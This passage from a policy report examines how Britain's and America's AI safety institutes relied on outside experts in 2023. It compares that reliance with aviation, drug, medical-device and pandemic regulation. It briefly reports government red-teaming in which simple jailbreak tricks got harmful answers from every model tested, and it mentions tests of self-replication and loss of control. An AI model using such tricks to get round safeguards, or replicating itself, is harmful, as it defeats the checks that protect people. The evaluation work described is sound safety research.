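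The DEF CON exercise is evidence that the US government cared about more than catastrophes. It also fits the idea that suppliers of expertise influence the tests, because the group that produced it was interested in the everyday harms it tested. The reporting list in the executive order two months later left out bias and privacy, so the exercise had little visible effect on it.

### How outsiders could influence the choice

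Officials' choice of outside experts could have affected which risks they tested. An adviser might recommend former colleagues, for example, who then help decide what to study. The pool of experts was small enough for the same people to matter in both Britain and the United States. In September 2023 Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce named Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton as the researchers it would work with at RAND. Alstott's recommendations to the Senate later appeared in Biden's order, and Mouton was leading RAND's study of biological attacks. Both governments listened to the same small group, but they might have chosen the same risks if they had asked other people.

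Suppliers can also influence the choice by having a test ready. An existing test can produce a result within weeks, while a test for a newly chosen risk may take a year to develop. Even an official with no opinion about AI would be tempted to start with the existing test. The AI Safety Institute came close to admitting this in February 2024, when it said it had chosen risks that were significant and plausible, and where it had "been able to establish in-house capability or partner with those that have it".

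The availability of suppliers is the best-supported influence on which risks were tested, but a shortage of suppliers does not fully explain why so few tests covered social effects. In November 2023, DSIT named several British sources of work on social effects, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Neither was among the Taskforce's 11 partners. The Taskforce could probably have found more help on bias if it had made bias a priority.

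Shared assumptions are the hardest influence to detect. If everyone in a meeting already thinks that a rare catastrophe matters more than a common injustice, nobody has to argue for it and the minutes will show no disagreement. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper about dominant technology companies, argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from experts who have their own interests in the matter. The argument applies less well to ARC Evals, which sold no models, though a nonprofit can also gain influence when a government adopts its view of the problem.

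### Whether ministers already wanted these tests

Security officials had their own reasons to want tests for biological and cyber risks, and they held three of the seven seats on the Taskforce's first advisory board. In a September 2023 statement to Parliament, ministers said that frontier AI could pose significant risks to public safety and global security. DSIT had cited secrecy as a reason for governments to run the biological and cyber tests. Secrecy was also a good reason to prioritise them, since universities could study biased career advice without a security clearance. Britain also had existing regulators for discrimination and data protection.

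The security explanation does not rule out outside influence, because ministers' own ideas may have come from outsiders. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the institute originated in a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalls them warning that AI was improving ever faster and would have major effects on jobs, the work of government and national security. The companies therefore had a chance to influence the government before most of the borrowed evaluators arrived. But Sunak did not turn all their warnings into tests, since none of the published summit demonstrations measured effects on jobs.

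The timing also fits both explanations. The Taskforce began in April 2023 with a broader mission that included finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities. By September it had added "Frontier" to its name, and it announced its first partners in the same report. In November, DSIT moved the other parts of the mission elsewhere in the department. A dated plan would show whether ministers had settled on a narrower list before choosing partners, but the government has not published one.

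### The critics' case and the replies

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained to Politico in October 2023 about a push to treat long-term risk as the only thing that mattered. He asked what evidence supported the predictions and how likely they were to come true. Deborah Raji objected to licensing out of concern about market power.

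Their objections require different replies. Venkatasubramanian's is partly about evidence, which a government can gather by testing. He should have welcomed results like RAND's finding that models gave no measurable help with planning a biological attack. It would be odd to refuse to test a risk because the people worried about it had not yet proved it. But testing takes money and staff, and he was right to ask for some evidence that a risk was likely before a government committed most of its small team to it.

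Raji's concern applies more to licences than to the choice of tests, but the two are linked. A government that regulates only the abilities of the largest models may do nothing about existing harms from smaller systems. Open Philanthropy did not address this question of priorities when it denied choosing the fellows in Congress.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and concluded in February 2024 that the government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". It called concerns about human extinction exaggerated and wanted better assessments of discrimination, bias and data protection.

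The committee still wanted ministers to continue security tests. Its list of urgent problems included cybercrime, terrorism and child sexual abuse material. It thought a catastrophe causing more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage was unlikely within three years but could not be ruled out, and it wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk models. Much of its complaint about narrowness came from a fear that Britain would miss the commercial benefits of AI. Critics who want more work on discrimination can cite this report, but they should also mention its support for security tests and its commercial concerns.

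A week after the committee reported, the AI Safety Institute published a plan that included a team on social impacts under Chris Summerfield. The institute acknowledged that its first agenda left out other risks and said it would build the capacity to study them in time. It said it had scoped that agenda through "engagement across industry and academia", without mentioning civil society. Michelle Donelan mentioned civil society groups in her replies to the committee, but the government did not publish a list of the risks each group had proposed.

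Jack Stilgoe, a professor at University College London who had criticised the focus on human extinction, was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of risks in the summit's final declaration, according to The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks*. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* also lists the spread of AI through society as one of four main subjects of discussion. But adding a risk to a declaration takes little effort, while each test takes up staff time, so the demonstrations are better evidence of what the Taskforce considered important.

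### Studies of capture in AI policy

Researchers have studied outside influence on AI policy mainly by interviewing people and by categorizing the content of news reports. Neither method has yet shown who chose the risks that governments tested in 2023.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts from government, research and civil society in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a table of ways companies can influence policy, asked which mattered most, and coded the transcripts. They counted industry influence as capture only when it led to a policy that goes against the public interest.

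Interviewees in 15 of the 17 sessions pointed to agenda-setting, which includes drawing attention towards some harms and away from others. Some described companies choosing the measures people use to judge safety. Seven worried that officials defer to people with technical or social status. None suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, and most did not think companies had captured US policy. Most feared that industry influence would make regulation too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, as Raji feared, and two of them doubted that it applied.

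The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some answers. More importantly, Wei and colleagues looked only at companies, so their results offer little evidence about Open Philanthropy or nonprofit evaluators. They acknowledged that other interest groups may influence policy in different ways. The project was based at RAND and funded by gifts from RAND's supporters, and a wider study would also have to examine RAND's own role in London and Washington.

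Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, coded 100 news articles for 27 mechanisms, such as lobbying, officials moving to companies, and governments adopting the industry's framing of a problem. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories from around the time of the British, Korean and French AI summits, including 26 from around the British summit. Two people coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

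They counted 249 examples of these mechanisms and found at least one in all but 11 articles. But the count depended heavily on how they selected the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of those from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Before discussion, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 articles and had none in common for 35.

Agreement after discussion is normal in this kind of research, but such low initial agreement shows how much the labels depend on judgement. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledged that their counts do not measure the extent of capture or show that any mechanism changed a rule. They still urged policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which is a much stronger conclusion than a count of news stories alone can support.

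A better study of the 2023 decisions would use the Taskforce's dated plans and emails to show who proposed each test, which proposals officials rejected, and whether the priorities changed after a partner joined. The government holds most of this material and could release much of it without revealing how the tests work.

### The change of remit in 2025

A change of government later provided a rough test of the competing explanations. In February 2025 the Labour government, which had taken office the previous July, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

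Labour ministers had not appointed the original advisers or chosen the first partners, and they could have widened the agenda, but they narrowed it further. This supports the view that governments want security tests for their own reasons, not because the outside experts of 2023 pushed them into it. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, also said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that work on bias had already become a small part of it.

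President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but his administration still wanted to know about the dangers at the top of the order's list. NIST went on to buy tests for chemical, biological and hacking risks that year.

The British case is an imperfect test, because many of the people stayed. Ian Hogarth was still the institute's chair, and Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving still held senior posts. Ministers also had diplomatic reasons to drop the word "safety". Three days before the name change, the UK had joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, and the Trump administration was hostile to efforts to reduce bias in AI. A government trying to stay close to Washington might have made the same announcement whatever its experts advised.

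The institute continued some work on social effects but gave up its particular concern with bias, which it had itself tested for in 2023 without naming an outside partner. Summerfield, whom it had hired to lead the work on social effects, later became a research director, according to AISI.

AISI kept researching loss of control after the change, and outside experts seem to have had more influence on this choice. It now describes its mission as evaluating risks to national security and public safety, but its technical work also includes "safeguards, alignment, and control". Security agencies had an obvious interest in safeguards against weapons and hacking, but much less history of studying whether an AI system shares human aims. That was Irving's field before he joined the government, and Redwood and Apollo had brought the subject to Bletchley.

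## Measuring how much time the borrowing saved

Governments accepted the risk of outside influence mainly because they wanted to start testing quickly. The UK, which borrowed more people and tests in 2023, began evaluating models about six months after it announced the first funding for its Taskforce. The US took up to a year to begin after announcing its own institute. But both countries took slightly more than a year from those same dates to publish a first result. The UK's biggest advantage was also an early promise of access to models, which came from the prime minister before the outside testers arrived.

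### The two timelines

The UK intervals below start on the day the government announced the Taskforce's initial £100 million, and the US intervals start on the day the US institute was announced.

| Milestone | UK date | Weeks | US date | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 24 April 2023 (first funding) | 0 | 1 November 2023 (announcement) | 0 |
| First agreement on access | 12 June 2023 | 7 | 29 August 2024 | 43 |
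| First technical lead | 7 September 2023 | 19 | 7 February 2024 | 14 |
| First model tested | November 2023 | 27 to 31 | By 22 October 2024 | At most 51 |
| First test before a model's release | By 5 February 2024 | At most 41 | By 22 October 2024 | At most 51 |
| First published result | 20 May 2024 | 56 | 19 November 2024 | 55 |

The UK AI Security Institute dates its first evaluations to November 2023 without giving the day. The US institute's start date is not public. The first model it is known to have tested was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it had finished testing by the model's release on 22 October 2024. The written accounts of the Bletchley demonstrations do not count here as a first result, because the UK institute did not consider the demonstrations robust evaluations.

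Britain published 26 weeks before the US, but its starting point was also 27 weeks earlier, so by this measure borrowing saved no time.

That conclusion depends on a debatable starting date. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers had already announced the Taskforce in March 2023, and counting from then would make Britain slower than the US. But the body planned in April was to spend its money on AI infrastructure and public services, with safety as only part of its job. Counting from 18 June 2023, when the government named Ian Hogarth as chair, the UK found its technical lead in 12 weeks and published in 48, seven weeks faster than the US.

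The widest gap is in access. Rishi Sunak got the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to agree to early access at their Downing Street meeting in May 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). He announced the promise in a speech on 12 June (UK government (2023)), 12 weeks before the Taskforce named its first partners, so the partnerships did not produce it. The promise of "early or priority access" was also much vaguer than what the Americans got later. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes written agreements covering major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, before and after release.

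The US promoted an existing employee to be its technical lead. Elham Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser when she became chief technology officer of the U.S. AI Safety Institute (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). Bringing in Paul Christiano from outside took 24 weeks (NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

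### Other explanations for the gap

Money could explain the difference in speed just as well as borrowing does. The UK's £100 million was available from the start, and TIME put the British institute's funding at about ten times that of its American counterpart. NIST got $10 million for AI evaluation from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for federal technology projects, but only from July 2024, according to the fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. NIST announced its first access agreements the following month.

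Britain's prime minister also asked for access in person, and its summit gave everyone a deadline. The US had more potential legal power over the companies, most of which are American, but Biden's order required them to report their own test results, not to hand over models.

The British and American cases are not independent either. In *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, Donelan set out an April 2024 agreement between the two governments to test models jointly and share research, access and staff. The first American result came from a joint exercise with the British institute, which had been testing models for almost a year. Some of the time Britain gained by borrowing may therefore have helped the US too. The US also hired outsiders, so neither case shows how long the work would have taken without them.

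The content of the first British tests is better evidence that borrowing saved time. To test models working as agents, the institute took most of its tasks from METR (formerly ARC Evals) and GAIA, a public set of problems for AI assistants, and wrote only two itself. Some of METR's tasks would take a skilled programmer up to 20 hours, so writing and checking replacements would have been slow.

The institute ran that exercise in April 2024, about five months after ARC Evals' demonstration at Bletchley. A reasonable guess is that borrowing brought its work on agents forward by at least five months. It probably saved much less time in chemistry and biology, where the institute had its own private questions.

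### What the first UK results measured

UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* covered five models that were already publicly available. The institute called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

| Area | What the models had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 83 challenges for high-school students, 12 for university students and 10 private ones | The best models solved more than half of the high-school set but few university problems |
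| Chemistry and biology | More than 600 private questions written by experts | Most models did about as well as people with PhDs or similar experience |
| Agents | Software and other computer tasks, some short and some long | Two models completed 20–40% of the short tasks; none completed a long one |
| Safeguards | Harmful requests, with and without simple tricks to get past refusals | With the tricks, every model tested complied at least once in five tries on almost every question |

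For the safeguards test, the institute also checked whether the tricks it used to get models to comply with harmful requests made their answers worse, since a nonsensical answer is less dangerous. It tried the tricks on harmless questions about similar subjects and found no substantial drop in accuracy, so the models' answers to the harmful questions were probably useful too.

The comparison with experts was weaker. Only two experts answered the basic biology questions and three answered those on advanced chemistry, though the test of their knowledge was fair, since they could search the web and spend up to an hour on each question. The language model that marked the answers almost never passed one that humans had marked wrong, but it often disagreed with them about partly correct answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, its agreement with humans was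 0.52, compared with 0.8 among the humans themselves.

The institute did not report on any unreleased model or publish results on bias or other social effects. It tested the models' knowledge of biology, but not whether they could plan an experiment or help a novice carry one out. It acknowledged most of these gaps.

Outsiders could repeat only part of the exercise. Many of the hacking challenges, agent tasks and harmful requests were public, and the institute had released its testing software, Inspect. But it kept its own questions and tricks private for security reasons, and it did not name the models. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) noted that nobody outside the institute knew whether it had tested the latest versions. Each developer received detailed findings about its own model, so the companies learned more than the public did.

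### The first American result

The US institute published later, but its work was easier to check. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* named the model and compared it with its predecessor and two OpenAI models. The US institute used publicly available hacking challenges and methods for getting past safeguards. The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) includes the instructions given to the model that graded the safeguards test.

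The upgraded Claude solved 13 of the 40 hacking challenges in the US set (32.5%), and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). The British institute used 47 challenges of its own choosing, 32 of them private, and found the upgraded Claude ahead on those at "apprentice" level, by 36% to 29%. The results do not contradict each other, since the institutes used different tasks and warned that small differences might mean nothing. But an official who saw only one set could have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model was better at hacking.

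In biology, the US institute found that Claude usually scored well below human experts on multiple-choice research questions, but sometimes beat the experts when testers gave it specialist software. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings. Both institutes routinely got past Claude's safeguards.

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their findings before the release and published them four weeks afterward. They called the results preliminary because they had limited time and resources. Their second joint report, on OpenAI's o1, followed in December (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

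### The national laboratories

The US also had experts whom it didn't need to find through nonprofits. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, which study nuclear weapons, among many other subjects, and which in 2024 ran four of the world's ten fastest supercomputers. In the U.S. Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the Commerce Department, the two departments divided the testing between them:

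- The Energy Department would lead tests for nuclear and radiological threats, and carry out both classified and unclassified tests for chemical and biological ones.
- The Commerce Department, through NIST, would lead unclassified tests for a wider range of dangers, including hacking and loss of human control.
- Commerce would also negotiate with AI companies for access on behalf of both.

Under their arrangements with the companies, the British testers did not enter classified information into the models. Geoffrey Irving told TIME that they could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that gives detailed advice on one could do the same for a dangerous one. This is a sensible way to test general laboratory skills, but it cannot show whether a model knows a particular weapons secret. The Energy Department offered cleared staff the use of classified computing systems, where testers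 could ask about such secrets directly if a company agreed to put its model there.

The laboratories had decades of experience with weapons and no AI model to sell, but arranging to use them took time. NIST's director signed the memorandum on 22 August 2024, 42 weeks after the US announced its institute and only a week before the access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The memorandum was not legally binding and provided no money. It records what the departments intended to do, so it is not evidence that they carried out any tests.

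Contractors run most of the laboratories, so even this expertise was partly borrowed. But the arrangement is older and much better understood than a secondment from a new nonprofit, and the staff already work under government security rules. The US was right to use the laboratories for nuclear questions, though they were a less obvious source of people who knew how to get the best performance out of a language model.

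### Access that experts could not supply

Neither borrowed experts nor government scientists could give officials the right to test models before release. After the Bletchley summit, Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) noted that it was unclear which models governments would test, or when. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's official statement from the summit, called for tests before and after release but set no dates and no penalty for refusing.

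In March 2024 the UK government's *Spring Budget puts UK on fast-track to becoming science and technology superpower* announced that the AI Security Institute had carried out the world's first government evaluations of frontier models before and after release. But on 17 May the Ada Lovelace Institute, citing recent press reports, wrote that three of the four main developers had not given Britain the early access it had requested to their latest models. Three days later, the AI Security Institute described "real engagement" from the companies, though the only completed test it mentioned was of one unreleased model. Both accounts could be true if one company had cooperated and the others were still negotiating.

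TIME reported that by January 2025 the institute had tested at least three models before release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ilott and Leung write in *Our First Year* that the institute evaluated 16 models in its first year, so most of its work may have come too late to influence the original release.

The 2023 negotiations showed that the government had little leverage. It asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let it examine the models much more deeply. The companies refused, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. The two sides settled on remote access to models on the companies' computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, because a developer that could watch the tests might learn how to pass them.

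Irving had led safety teams at two of these companies, but that did not entitle him to their model weights once he worked for the government. He told TIME that, given the institute's level of access, some experiments needed to rule out dangers could be run only inside the companies. He also acknowledged that, in a voluntary system, it was hard not to protect good relations with them.

### Whether the skill stayed

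A government is more likely to keep borrowed knowledge after an expert leaves if someone has turned that knowledge into software. By November 2024 other governments and some leading developers were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung, and the institute was adding dozens of ready-made tests to it. The institute later released Inspect Cyber, an open version of its system for testing AI agents' hacking skills (AISI). A new recruit can now run a test without the person who designed it, but still needs experience to get the best out of an unfamiliar model.

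The UK AI Security Institute's testing record is stronger evidence, because the testing continued after several of the early staff had left. By the time of its 2025 trends report, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems. It found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It could measure that change only because it had run comparable tests for almost two years.

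The institute also filled some gaps in its first results. In 2024 it had mainly tested models' knowledge of biology. Later it had them write full laboratory protocols, scored these on a ten-point scale, and checked in a real laboratory that some of the protocols worked. Models' success rate on its tests of self-replication, the subject ARC Evals had specialised in, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute does not say how much of ARC Evals' original work remains in those tests, but it no longer needs another organisation to run them. It was still publishing evaluations of new models in spring 2026, including one of the hacking skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (AISI).

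The American institute also kept testing after it was renamed CAISI. In 2026 it assessed the abilities, security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and described its test set-up in an appendix.

Britain kept borrowing expertise as it built up its own. By February 2024 the institute had more than 20 partner organisations, about twice as many as before the summit, and Hogarth said they were helping to build its tests. In May 2026 the institute announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing dangerous abilities and safeguards. Microsoft has far more computing power and engineering staff than the nonprofits Britain worked with in 2023, but it also sells AI.

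## Safeguards used by older regulators, and where AI differs

Governments borrowed expertise from interested parties long before they tested AI. Boeing's engineers check much of each new Boeing design on behalf of the US government. Specialists who consult for drug companies vote on whether those companies' drugs should go on sale, and European makers of medical devices choose and pay their own inspectors. These arrangements usually work, but some have failed badly. In aviation and medical devices, officials had the legal power to step in but learned too late that they needed to.

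### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an American aircraft design before airlines can use it. Its staff is limited, so the law lets it delegate much of the checking to qualified people outside the agency, including the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees form a separate unit that is paid by Boeing but acts for the FAA when deciding whether part of a design meets the rules. The FAA is supposed to check the risky and unfamiliar parts itself, and it remains responsible for the final certificate.

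The system seemed to work well for years. US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while flying more than 10 million flights a year, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after two new 737 MAX aircraft crashed abroad, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one of the plane's two angle sensors, and that sensor gave false readings in both crashes.

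The FAA had delegated more of the work to Boeing as the project went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 certification tasks, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. In a survey Boeing ran that month, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA said they had experienced "undue pressure". Some raised safety concerns inside the company but did not pass them to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

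A partisan report deserves some caution, but the Department of Transportation's own watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), reached similar conclusions. It found that Boeing's structure did not give the delegated employees enough independence, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process, so checking only for compliance would not have revealed these problems.

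The FAA also had problems that it could not have solved by hiring everyone directly instead of borrowing staff. Its senior managers sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in a dispute over the 737 MAX's rudder cables. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's certification staff said that there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety.

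Fines had not changed Boeing's behaviour much either. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations into the company. The FAA settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more if Boeing broke the terms. Boeing had made more than $80 billion in gross profit over roughly the period of the violations. One term of the settlement barred the two most senior people in the delegated unit from advocating for Boeing. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the extra penalties.

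The more effective safeguard was the FAA's power to take work back. After the crashes, it stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX, and later for the 787. Each new plane needs one of these certificates before delivery. When the FAA returned some of this work, it said its inspectors would have more time to watch critical stages of assembly. Boeing regained the full authority on 20 July 2026, after months of safety reviews, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026). The FAA also set an end date for the wider delegation, which it renewed for three years in May 2025. But two of the watchdog's 14 recommendations are still listed as open, including one to update the rules for adding new technology to an existing design, as Boeing did with MCAS.

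Like Boeing's delegated staff, ARC Evals had no duty to tell outsiders what it found when it tested GPT-4. It was much more independent in other ways, because OpenAI did not pay its staff. But the FAA could have ordered those Boeing staff to report their concerns, and no government had that power over ARC Evals.

### Drug advisers with company ties

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members hear the evidence and vote in public, and the FDA then makes its own decision. Federal law bars members from matters that affect their finances unless the agency grants a waiver, usually because it judges that the need for their expertise outweighs the risk from the conflict. In 2007 Congress told the FDA to publish these waivers before meetings and to grant fewer each year. Congress dropped the annual cuts in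 2012 but kept the disclosure requirement.

The most notorious case came in February 2005, when an FDA advisory committee of 32 considered painkillers that raised the risk of heart attacks. It voted 17 to 15 to let Merck's Vioxx return to the market and 17 to 13 to keep Pfizer's Bextra on sale. The New York Times then reported that ten members had ties to the drugs' makers and had voted nine to one in favor of each drug. Without them, the committee would have voted 14 to 8 against Vioxx and 12 to 8 against Bextra. The FDA did not have to follow the committee's advice. In April it asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra, and Vioxx never returned to the market.

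That case was unusual. In a 2006 paper in the medical journal JAMA, Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 FDA drug committee meetings held from 2001 to 2004. At least one participant disclosed a conflict of interest at 73% of the meetings. Leaving out the votes of people with conflicts would have reduced support for the drug in most cases but would not have changed any majority.

Genevieve Pham-Kanter followed 1,379 committee members over 15 years in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014). Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval had about 1.5 times the odds of voting in its favor as members with no ties. Members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone had about five times the odds. If half the members without ties voted for a drug, about 60% of the first group and 83% of the second would vote for it. Members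 with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

Money may not have caused all of this, because companies probably prefer advisers who already like their drugs. Whatever the cause, the result suggests that an adviser who depends on one company is a greater risk than one who works for several. A register that records only "has industry ties" would hide that difference.

Researchers could do this work only because the FDA published each voter's name, vote and declared interests. The UK government did not publish what each member of the Taskforce's advisory board advised, so nobody could repeat the work for that board.

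### Company-paid inspectors and the PIP implants

A medical device sold in the European Union often needs a certificate from a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has approved to check products against EU rules. Many of these bodies are private firms. The manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) chose the German firm TÜV Rheinland to check its breast implants. PIP had approval to use medical silicone but filled many of its implants with cheaper industrial silicone and hid this from inspectors. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice. According to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment, the firm never checked PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants themselves. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that implants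 were rupturing. About 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it and that it had followed the rules. The court partly supported the second claim, ruling that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act on any evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. It left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages. In 2021, 11 years after the discovery, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

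Liability gives an inspector a reason to be careful, but it came far too late to protect these patients. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation dealt with the problem more directly by requiring notified bodies to make a surprise inspection at least once every five years and test samples of the manufacturer's products. A fraudulent manufacturer can prepare clean records for an announced visit much more easily than it can keep the wrong silicone out of every sample.

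### Scientific advice during Covid

Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) had much less formal power than a notified body but far more influence. Its members told ministers how Covid was likely to spread and what might slow it. The government kept their names secret at first, then published most of them in May 2020. It published their declared interests that December, about 11 months after the group's first Covid meeting.

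The delay caused trouble for Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who co-chaired SAGE. In September 2020 the Daily Telegraph reported that he held about £600,000 of shares in his former employer, the drug company GSK, which was developing a vaccine. The government replied that he had no part in commercial decisions about vaccines. He had not taken the shares secretly, but he had to answer questions that an earlier register could have settled. Ian Hogarth later had the same problem for longer at the AI Taskforce.

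SAGE's most serious weakness was groupthink, which had little to do with shares. In October 2021 two House of Commons committees concluded that scientists and ministers had fallen into "groupthink" early in the pandemic, and that SAGE had drawn on too few experts from abroad. The Covid Inquiry repeated the warning in 2024 and recommended red teams, here meaning outsiders who challenge the official advice, much as the Lords committee had suggested for AI policy.

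Some challenge to the official scientific advice came without the government's help. In May 2020 David King, a former chief scientific adviser, set up a rival group called Independent SAGE, which held its meetings in public. Ministers were free to ignore it, and it had its own opinions about policy. But journalists and MPs could compare its advice with the official advice, because universities employed many epidemiologists whose jobs did not depend on the government.

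### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model for AI

When ministers announced the AI Taskforce's first funding in April 2023, they said they were modelling it on the Vaccine Taskforce of 2020, and the two closely resembled each other. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, appointed Kate Bingham to chair the Vaccine Taskforce without an open competition. Bingham was a venture capitalist who invested in new medicines, and she worked unpaid from May to December 2020. She reported directly to the prime minister, as Hogarth later did, and her team came from industry and the civil service.

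Bingham's background was useful because the job resembled investing. Nobody knew which vaccines would work, so the Taskforce backed seven candidates of several types and expected some to fail. In December 2020 Britain became the first country to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine after a large trial. An ordinary procurement process would probably not have moved as quickly.

But the Vaccine Taskforce did not judge whether the vaccines were safe. Pfizer and BioNTech tested their vaccine on more than 40,000 volunteers, about half of whom got a placebo. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which had its own staff and legal powers, then examined the results. If Bingham had favoured a poor vaccine, the trial would probably have exposed it and the regulator could have refused it.

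The AI Taskforce both brought in outside suppliers at speed and decided what counted as a good test, with no separate regulator to check its judgement. Ministers had copied the fast, well-connected part of the vaccine effort but not the slower regulatory part, which had made it fairly safe to have a chair with industry ties. The risk was smaller in one way, because the AI Taskforce did not license anything, so a weak test could not by itself put a dangerous model on sale, though it could still give ministers false reassurance.

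### Comparing the safeguards

The older regimes used six main safeguards. Britain and the United States had only weak versions of them for AI in 2023:

| Safeguard | An older example | AI testing in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power over the firm | The FAA can refuse a certificate or take back delegated work | Testers could not demand a model or delay its release |
| Published standards | A vaccine maker has to show results from controlled trials | Evaluators mostly wrote their own tests |
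| Liability | Patients sued TÜV Rheinland | No published terms made an evaluator answerable to the public |
| Cooling-off period | A US accounting firm cannot audit a listed company whose finance chief worked on its audit in the past year | UK departments could impose a waiting period on leavers, case by case |
| Open register | The FDA posts conflict waivers before a meeting | DSIT published Hogarth's interests after 16 months |
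| Competing advice | Independent SAGE challenged SAGE in public | Most of the UK's partners covered different subjects, so they rarely checked one another |

Legal power helped most in these cases. The FDA could reject a committee's advice on Bextra, and the FAA could take back Boeing's certificates. But the FAA had the same power before the crashes and did not use it because it did not understand MCAS. A government that gained the right to inspect every AI model would still need people who knew what to look for, so it would probably keep borrowing some of them.

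Registers cost little and help outsiders ask better questions, but officials cannot use them to predict how an adviser will behave. At the FDA meetings that Lurie and colleagues studied, advisers who had disclosed conflicts still voted, and in most cases their votes increased support for the drug. Cooling-off periods have a narrower use, mainly against people who treat a future employer leniently. They do little about someone like a Boeing engineer who never leaves the company.

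The 737 MAX case also suggests a safeguard that is missing from the table, a duty to report serious concerns directly to the government. It would cost little, and it would have applied to the people who knew most about the plane. For AI, an evaluator with this duty could still keep trade secrets from the public. Some developers might refuse to work with such an evaluator, which is a real drawback while their cooperation is voluntary.

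### Whether AI was really a special case

Officials had four main reasons to treat AI testing as unusual. Developers controlled access to the models, nobody had settled how to measure the risks, the experts were few and closely connected, and companies took part voluntarily. All four were true in 2023, but most had also been true of some older industry in its early years.

Drug regulators once had very little access to a product before it went on sale. Under the first federal drug law, in 1906, American companies could sell a new medicine without sending the government any evidence. Congress changed this in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. By contrast, the federal government gained the power to certify aircraft in 1926, when commercial flying was young.

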